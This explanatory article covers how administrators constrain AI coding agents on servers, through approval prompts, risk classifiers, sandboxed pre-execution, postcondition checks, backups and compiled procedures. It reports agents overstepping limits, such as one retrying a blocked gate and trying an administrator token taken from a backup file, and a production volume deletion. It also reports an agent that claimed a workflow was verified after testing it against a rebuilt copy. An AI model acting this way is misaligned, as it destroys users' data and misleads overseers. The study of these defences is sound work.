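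Many harnesses have an allow list of commands that run without approval, and these lists tend to grow until they no longer restrict much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules covered entire interpreters such as Python, which let an agent run any Python program and so do anything the user can do.

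A written instruction is weaker than either kind of limit. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks with boundaries they were not supposed to cross. With a neutral instruction file and no enforcement, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. An enforced gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these steps, the gate refused an agent seven times as it tried to clear a lock through an address that deletes calendar data. The agent reported that it had tried every credential, including an administrator token from a backup file. The results without a gate suggest that agents usually stay within bounds, but 4 crossings in 60 runs is far too many for unattended work on a production server.

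### Approval prompts and habituation

Most coding harnesses can ask a person before running a command, but this takes time. The longer nginx route has 15 turns, so approving every command on 200 servers would mean about 3,000 approval requests. At ten seconds each, they would take more than eight hours. Pauses for approval can also let the prompt cache expire, as the cost data showed.

People also stop reading permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them, though this proves little by itself because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6 percent). Anthropic's automatic classifier, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

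From the published counts, the decisions combine as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the distracted reviewer and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding such a reviewer to a classifier therefore achieves almost nothing, and the reviewer still faces all the interruptions.

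About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session caught it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Defenders of human review reply that the testers were working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and that an administrator responsible for a live database would presumably read more carefully. They also point out that the company that ran the study sells an alternative to human review. Finally, they argue that people do object when the question is worth their attention, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with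 3 percent of individual commands.

The PocketOS founder wants stricter confirmation for destructive operations, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Both positions are compatible with the study, because habituation comes from prompts for routine commands such as `ls` and `nginx -t`. An administrator who sees one prompt a week, always for an irreversible action, has far less reason to approve it without reading it.

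The database toolkit Prisma puts such a prompt in the tool instead of the harness. When Prisma detects that an agent is running it, it blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents. This protects the database even if the harness has no checks, but only from commands that go through Prisma.

### Risk classifiers

A classifier is a model that reviews proposed actions in place of a person. In the original version of auto mode, Claude Code allowed read-only tools and file edits inside the project directory automatically and sent everything else, including shell commands, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a wrong decision, or the tool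 results, which might contain hostile instructions.

| Test set | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, 3,000 nginx commands would produce about 12 false blocks. The agent usually needs one more turn after each, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the process if the run is unattended. The rate could be higher in system administration, where a larger share of commands changes something outside a project directory.

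The 17 percent figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode produced much worse figures. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers wrote 128 scenarios around four tasks, including restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the 142 actions that the judges considered dangerous and blocked 19.8 percent of the 111 safe ones.

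The two results measure different things. More than half of the actions in the outside test counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work, and the vague requests made it hard to decide what the user had authorized. A language model did much of the labeling, with human verification. Still, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier because the harness's own rules had already let them through, so better judgment by the classifier would not have caught them. Anthropic justifies the exemption for project files on the grounds that version control makes edits reviewable. But an agent started in `/etc/nginx` would be editing live configuration, which is often not under version control.

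Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

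By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs started with a single prompt on the command line begin in manual mode. An administrator who tests a task interactively and then schedules it may therefore get different permission checks, and the input connection and time limits can also differ.

### Running the command before approving it

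Neither a person nor a model can tell from the text of the command `deploy-site 8080` what it will delete. Some programs have a dry run, which prints the intended changes without making them. For example, `apt-get -s install nginx` lists the packages it would install, and `rsync -anv` lists the files it would copy (`-n` makes the run a trial, and `-v` prints the names). A company script has a dry run only if somebody wrote one.

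Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a more general method called Caper. It works in five steps:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the proposed command there, with outside network access turned off, and records the system calls. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords.
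4. A language model compares this report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

For one dependency check, Caper reduced a 165-kilobyte record to a 3.4-kilobyte report. The report showed that the script had read a password file and tried to connect to outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. For `deploy-site`, Caper's report would list the deletion of `shop.conf`, which the user's request doesn't mention.

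Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER contains 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a reasonable-looking request would do harm. YoloFS-Ext resembles the `deploy-site` problem. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that contains a hidden deletion or overwrite. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

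| | Caper | Six other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on SABER | 6.7% | 14.8–21.2% |
| Harm on YoloFS-Ext | 7.8% | 35.3–94.1% |

Caper also blocked one of the 102 safe twins. Approvers that read only the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their twins, because the text is identical and they couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers gave the approver predicted effects instead of recorded ones, harm fell but false blocks didn't. The tests used one agent model and ran each task once. SABER is the fairer comparison, because the researchers built YoloFS-Ext themselves around the weakness that Caper addresses.

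The method suits a container better than a live server. Restoring a snapshot can't undo an email or a request to another company's API, which is why Caper turns off the network. In the PocketOS case, Caper would have shown that the command was trying to reach Railway. But an agent that manages servers at Railway needs that connection, and once an administrator allows it, Caper can't undo a deletion there. On a live server, restoring the whole machine to undo a command would also erase any customer orders that arrived while the command ran.

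### Checking the result from outside

The checks so far all ask whether a command is acceptable. A postcondition asks whether the machine is in the right state, however it got there. For the nginx server with the shop, an administrator could run this after the agent has finished:

```
curl -fsS http://localhost:8080/ | cmp - /srv/site/index.html &&
  systemctl is-enabled --quiet nginx &&
  curl -fsS -o /dev/null http://localhost:8090/
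```

The first line compares the page with the original file, the second checks that nginx will start at boot, and the third requests the shop. Only the third would catch the damage from `deploy-site`. Checks written from the instruction alone tend to leave out the third, since the instruction doesn't mention the shop.

Nobody can list everything that must stay the same, but comparing the configuration before and after covers a good part of it:

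```
cp -a /etc/nginx /root/nginx.before
# the agent works here
diff -r /root/nginx.before /etc/nginx
```

If the agent was asked to add one site, `diff` should report only one new file. Here it would also report that `shop.conf` exists only in the old copy.

After a reboot, a running process is not enough to show that a service works. Stack Overflow's *A Reboot Is Still a Deployment* (2026) proposes checking that the restarted machine has completed one of the service's real jobs with its real data. The article illustrates this with two small programs that take jobs from a shared queue. Its author stopped one and restarted it with a marker file missing, to imitate a disk that had failed to reconnect. The process was running, but the program's own check reported a missing dependency and the job remained unfinished. A monitor that only looked for the process would have reported success. The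 author wrote both programs, so the test shows that a process can run without doing its work, but doesn't measure how often this causes problems in practice.

For a request like the one in the Codex report, the postconditions could be that `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id` has changed, as it does at every boot, that `systemctl --failed` lists no new failures, and that each service has completed a job. Preparation also matters, because an agent told only to reboot might not think to put an unfinished job back in the queue, as the first program did in the rehearsal before it stopped. Requests to reboot will become more common, because Ubuntu's publisher announced in September 2026 that it would release a new kernel every week, and a new kernel takes effect only after a restart.

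### Backups and rollback

The copy of `/etc/nginx` also provides a way back. After a bad change, the administrator can restore it and restart the server:

```
rsync -a --delete /root/nginx.before/ /etc/nginx/
nginx -t && systemctl restart nginx
```

This works because configuration files rarely change on their own. Data is harder to restore, and the PocketOS case shows that a backup can fail when it is needed. Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Those backups could protect against a faulty update, but not against anyone with a token that could delete the volume. Backups need credentials that the agent cannot find, and should preferably be kept with a different provider.

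Delayed deletion would have been a simpler safeguard. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API removed them immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on about April 13, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the API bypassed the delay. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Such a delay requires little beyond two days of extra storage. However, it doesn't free disk space immediately, so an agent told to clean up a full disk may try to bypass it.

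A delay protects against deletion but not against wrong changes, such as a migration that raises every price twice. Undoing those requires a backup or a log of individual changes, and how much is lost depends partly on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. If the last backup was at 9:00, the agent made its mistake at 9:40 and a check found it at 10:10, restoring the backup discards 70 minutes of customers' orders. Taking a backup just before the agent starts would save most of the orders from the 40 minutes before the mistake, and running the postcondition check as soon as the agent finishes would save most of those from the 30 minutes after it.

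## Turning a repeated task into a fixed procedure

When a server needs the same job every night, an agent can work out the steps once and save them as a script or configuration file, which an ordinary program then runs each night without a model. An administrator can read the file and test it on a copy of the server before using it on the live one.

### Describing the end state instead of the commands

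The seven-line nginx script from the first example is already a fixed procedure. But if it ran every night, it would restart the web server each time, even when nothing had changed. Configuration-management tools avoid this by comparing the system's current state with the state the administrator wants and changing only what differs.

Ansible is a widely used tool of this kind. It connects to servers over the network and works through a playbook, a text file that lists what should be true of each server. As Ansible explains in its documentation, most of its modules (programs that each manage one kind of thing, such as packages or files) check whether the wanted state already holds and exit without acting if it does. The nginx task could look like this:

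```
- name: Serve the site on port 8080
  hosts: webservers
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: Install nginx
      ansible.builtin.apt:
        name: nginx
        state: present
        update_cache: true
    - name: Write the site configuration
      ansible.builtin.copy:
        content: "server { listen 8080; root /srv/site; }\n"
        dest: /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
      notify:
        - Test configuration
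        - Restart nginx
    - name: Run nginx now and at boot
      ansible.builtin.service:
        name: nginx
        state: started
        enabled: true
    - name: Apply any restart now
      ansible.builtin.meta: flush_handlers
    - name: Request the page
      ansible.builtin.uri:
        url: http://localhost:8080/
  handlers:
    - name: Test configuration
      ansible.builtin.command: nginx -t
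    - name: Restart nginx
      ansible.builtin.service:
        name: nginx
        state: restarted
```

The two entries at the bottom are handlers, which run only if a task that names them has changed something. They normally run after all the tasks have finished, according to Ansible's *Handlers* page. The `flush_handlers` line runs them earlier, so that the page request tests the new configuration. The table shows what Ansible would do in three situations.

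| Step | Fresh Ubuntu server | Second run | After someone edits `site.conf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install nginx | Changes | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Write `site.conf` | Changes | Nothing to do | Changes it back |
| Run nginx now and at boot | Nothing to do | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Test and restart | Runs | Doesn't run | Runs |

Ansible also has a built-in dry run, which the flags `--check --diff` turn on.

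A playbook can still go wrong on a second run. If `nginx -t` rejects a new configuration, the restart doesn't happen, but the faulty file stays on the disk. The next run finds that the file already matches the playbook, so it notifies no handler and reports no changes. The page request reveals the problem only if the old configuration fails to serve the page. Ansible also ignores anything the playbook doesn't mention, such as a second site added by hand.

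Replaying a list of commands is riskier than comparing the current state with the intended one. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a network configuration benchmark, describes four router commands that work the first time. When an agent runs them again, the third command briefly silences every connection until the fourth reopens the right one, and the router may lose contact with its neighbor in the meantime.

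### Agents that write infrastructure code

Current models can write a playbook as short as the nginx one, but longer files need checking. Terraform is a similar tool for cloud resources such as servers and databases. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) asked models to write Terraform files for 186 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Each file had to pass a syntax and settings check, a planning step that works out which resources to create, and a set of rules about what the user wanted.

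| Model and help | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o with documentation to consult | 70.4% |
| The same, with up to three retries after error messages | 84.4% |
| The same, with the rules in the prompt | 93.0% |

The last step suggests that many of the remaining failures came from requirements missing from the prompt. The retries used the same checks that determined the score, so an administrator would get the full benefit only with equally good checks. Jouini's tests also stopped at the plan without creating the resources. Both models are well behind current ones, which probably need fewer retries.

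### Recording one run: the LOOP Skill Engine

Another approach is to record the commands an agent uses and repeat them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, built the LOOP Skill Engine for tasks that run on a timer. It works in four steps:

1. **Record:** The user types something like `/loop 30m query-weather`. A model performs the task once, and the engine saves each tool call with its arguments and result.
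2. **Validate:** The engine rejects the recording if it is empty, if a result contains an error keyword, if the model used the file-editing tool or if it never used the file-writing tool. The model then keeps doing the task itself.
3. **Insert parameters:** The engine searches the text that the model wrote to files for times, dates and the results of earlier steps, and replaces them with placeholders. It starts with the longest match, so "Beijing, sunny, 25C" becomes one placeholder before the shorter "Beijing" can split it.
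4. **Replay:** At each interval, the engine fills in the current values and repeats the tool calls without a model.

The paper's title claims 99 percent success and 99 percent fewer tokens. The token figure comes from comparing 500 tokens per model run with a single recording of 1,050 tokens. A task that runs every 30 minutes would use 720,000 tokens a month with the model, so the recording saves 99.85 percent. For a daily task, it saves 93 percent over a month. The paper's table uses 500 tokens per run for every interval from five minutes to 24 hours, so its rows appear to be calculated by multiplication rather than measured separately. Any recording of that size would save more than 99 percent after 210 runs. The 500-token figure is also very low for an agent, since even the direct nginx run used 35,000.

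Wang and colleagues support the 99 percent success rate with a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that a correct recording always works afterward, apart from infrastructure failures. Their practical test was a task that reads the clock, fetches the weather in Beijing and writes it to a log. Replay took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 for the model. A hundred replays made the same sequence of calls, but this test checked only the sequence, so replays that logged "service unavailable" instead of the weather would also have passed.

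The weather task requires no decision and changes no service. LOOP recordings can't branch, and the engine doesn't check whether the output makes sense. LOOP's rules exclude a task that only restarts nginx, because the task writes no file, and they might reject a health check whose log contains the word "error".

Suppose an agent frees disk space by finding the largest log and deleting it with `rm -f`. A recording of this run would contain the log's name but not the reason for choosing it. Next month's replay would try to delete the same file, and if that file no longer existed, `rm -f` would still return 0 and the disk would stay full.

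### Building the procedure from several runs

One recording of a task can't show which details vary from one run to the next. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had an agent turn successful trajectories into workflows for three phone-app tasks: following artists, moving an alarm and deleting old songs. Most of each workflow is ordinary code. Where the code can't decide something, such as which genre the user means, a small model answers a multiple-choice question.

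On 30 new instances, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. The median run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. When built from only one trajectory, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 instances and the song workflow solved 2 of 10. With three trajectories, both solved all 10. The new instances had different users and data but reused instructions from the training set, so the test provides little evidence about requests worded in a new way.

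The agent that builds the procedure can also report a false success. In an early experiment, it rebuilt the music data from the trajectories, ran its workflow against that copy and reported the workflow as verified. García-Carrasco and colleagues then added a rule that every operation must reach the real system.

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) also found that programs based on a single run failed on new instances, and that adding the general form of the request fixed this. On 120 data-analysis tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, its programs were correct in every run, while the ordinary agent solved 79 percent of the tasks in all three of its runs. The programs also cut input from about 22,000 tokens to 321.

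Instructions based on a successful run can repeat a mistake made in that run. In one example from their work, an agent had to compare the percentage growth of two figures but compared the totals instead, and happened to get the right answer. Written instructions based on that run repeated the mistake, and accuracy on that type of task fell to 67 percent, below the 87 percent of an agent with no instructions. The process that wrote the program included a planning step, which caught the mistake.

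A cautious system may refuse to build a procedure at all. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) refused to compile one task because the recordings didn't establish how to carry out an irreversible action. It did compile a payment-request task, reducing it from 34 calls to 11. The resulting procedure passed 15 of 21 tests. In the failing tests, it handed the task over because the earlier runs had never included the necessary branch.

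The savings are much smaller when a model still directs the saved plan. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) reports reductions of 50 percent in cost and 27 percent in running time.

### When a fixed procedure pays for itself

Let B be the cost of building the procedure, a the cost of an agent run and r the cost of running the procedure. Building it pays once the number of runs exceeds:

```
B / (a - r)
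```

García-Carrasco and colleagues spent 6 to 13 cents turning each workflow into a fixed procedure, including the original agent runs, and calculate break-even points of 31, 41 and 50 runs. *Compiled AI* (2026) reports a break-even point of about 17 runs, since generating the code takes 9,600 tokens and each model call it replaces uses 552. Neither calculation includes a person's time.

A task that runs every 30 minutes runs 1,440 times in a 30-day month. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.51 per solved task on TerminalWorld, and at that price per run, the month would cost about $734. The table assumes that building the procedure costs as much as ten agent runs and that running it costs nothing. The lower price is for the 25-turn nginx run on Claude Haiku 5.5 with caching.

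| Agent run | Human review | Runs to break even | Every 30 minutes | Once a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.51 | None | 10 | 5 hours | 10 days |
| $0.51 | $100 | 207 | 4 days | 7 months |
| $0.011 | $100 | 9,101 | 6 months | 25 years |

If a person reviews the procedure, their time accounts for nearly all of B. With a cheap model, saving money is a poor reason to write a playbook for a nightly task, and consistency is a better one.

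Doing a task on another server also counts as another run, so installing nginx on 200 machines is 200 runs. Ansible can work on ten machines at a time if the administrator adds `-f 10`.

### When the machine changes

The main objection to fixed procedures is that the machines they run on change. A package gets a new name, a colleague moves a directory, or an update alters a command's output. An agent might notice the change and adapt, but a script repeats the same steps. It is a nuisance if the script stops with an error, but worse if it finishes without doing the work, because the failure can go unnoticed for months.

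In *PreAct*, Li (2026) found that saved programs for operating phones, desktops and websites could carry out their steps without completing the task. One program filled in a contact form and pressed Save, but the phone stored no contact. PreAct therefore resets the environment, runs each new program again and keeps it only if an independent test confirms the result. With this check, the agent solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks on its second pass than on its first. Without it, the agent solved 1.4 fewer because it kept reusing faulty programs. The check took longer than the original task. It also repeats the task's actions, so it isn't safe for tasks such as payments.

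During later runs, PreAct compares the screen with what the program expects before each step and returns control to the agent if they differ. On a server, a postcondition can play the same role:

```
ansible-playbook site.yml && /usr/local/bin/check-site ||
  start-agent "Find out why the site check failed. Change nothing."
```

Here `check-site` contains the administrator's own tests, and `start-agent` stands for the command that launches the agent. If one in 20 runs launched the agent, at $0.51 each time, the 30-minute task would cost about $37 a month instead of $734. LOOP lacks this step, so when a replayed command fails, the engine logs the error and tries the same recording again at the next interval.

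*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a production system at Microsoft that turns repeated tasks into fixed procedures. Agents there handle tens of thousands of network incidents a month. Fixed steps can replace most of the model's work only after at least ten successful agent runs, and all of it only after another 50 and a human review. One fixed procedure failed when a firmware update changed a command's output format. The system went back to using a model to interpret that output, then restored the fixed version after a series of clean runs.

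Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to about 45 percent. The agents' cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents doubled. Malik, who works on the system, had no comparison group, so cheaper models or easier incidents could explain part of the fall.

Handing control back works only if something detects the failure. Microsoft's procedure stopped because it couldn't read the new format. If it had read the wrong column instead, the system would have had to test the result to detect the error.

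The fallback also starts an agent when something unusual is wrong, possibly at night with nobody watching, so the agent should use a read-only account. The repair should be made in the playbook anyway, because if the agent corrected `site.conf` directly on the server, the next Ansible run would restore the old version.

### Tasks that stay with the agent

Diagnosis is the clearest case of work that is hard to turn into a fixed procedure, because each command depends on the result of the last. At Microsoft, new kinds of incident always start with an agent, and agents still ran about a quarter of all cases after eight months. Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Ansible, promotes a similar division of work, in which agents investigate and recommend while approved playbooks make the changes.

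An agent is also useful on an unfamiliar machine. The nginx playbook is written for a server that runs Ubuntu, has a finished page in `/srv/site` and has nothing else on port 8080. These conditions may not hold on a server that a company has inherited from a former supplier. An agent can check them with read-only commands and then adapt the playbook.

Building a procedure for a one-off change is rarely worth the work. Moving an old website to a new directory might take an agent ten turns, and nobody will need the steps again. If the change could destroy data, the administrator may still want the agent to write a script first, because a person can review the whole script before any of it runs.
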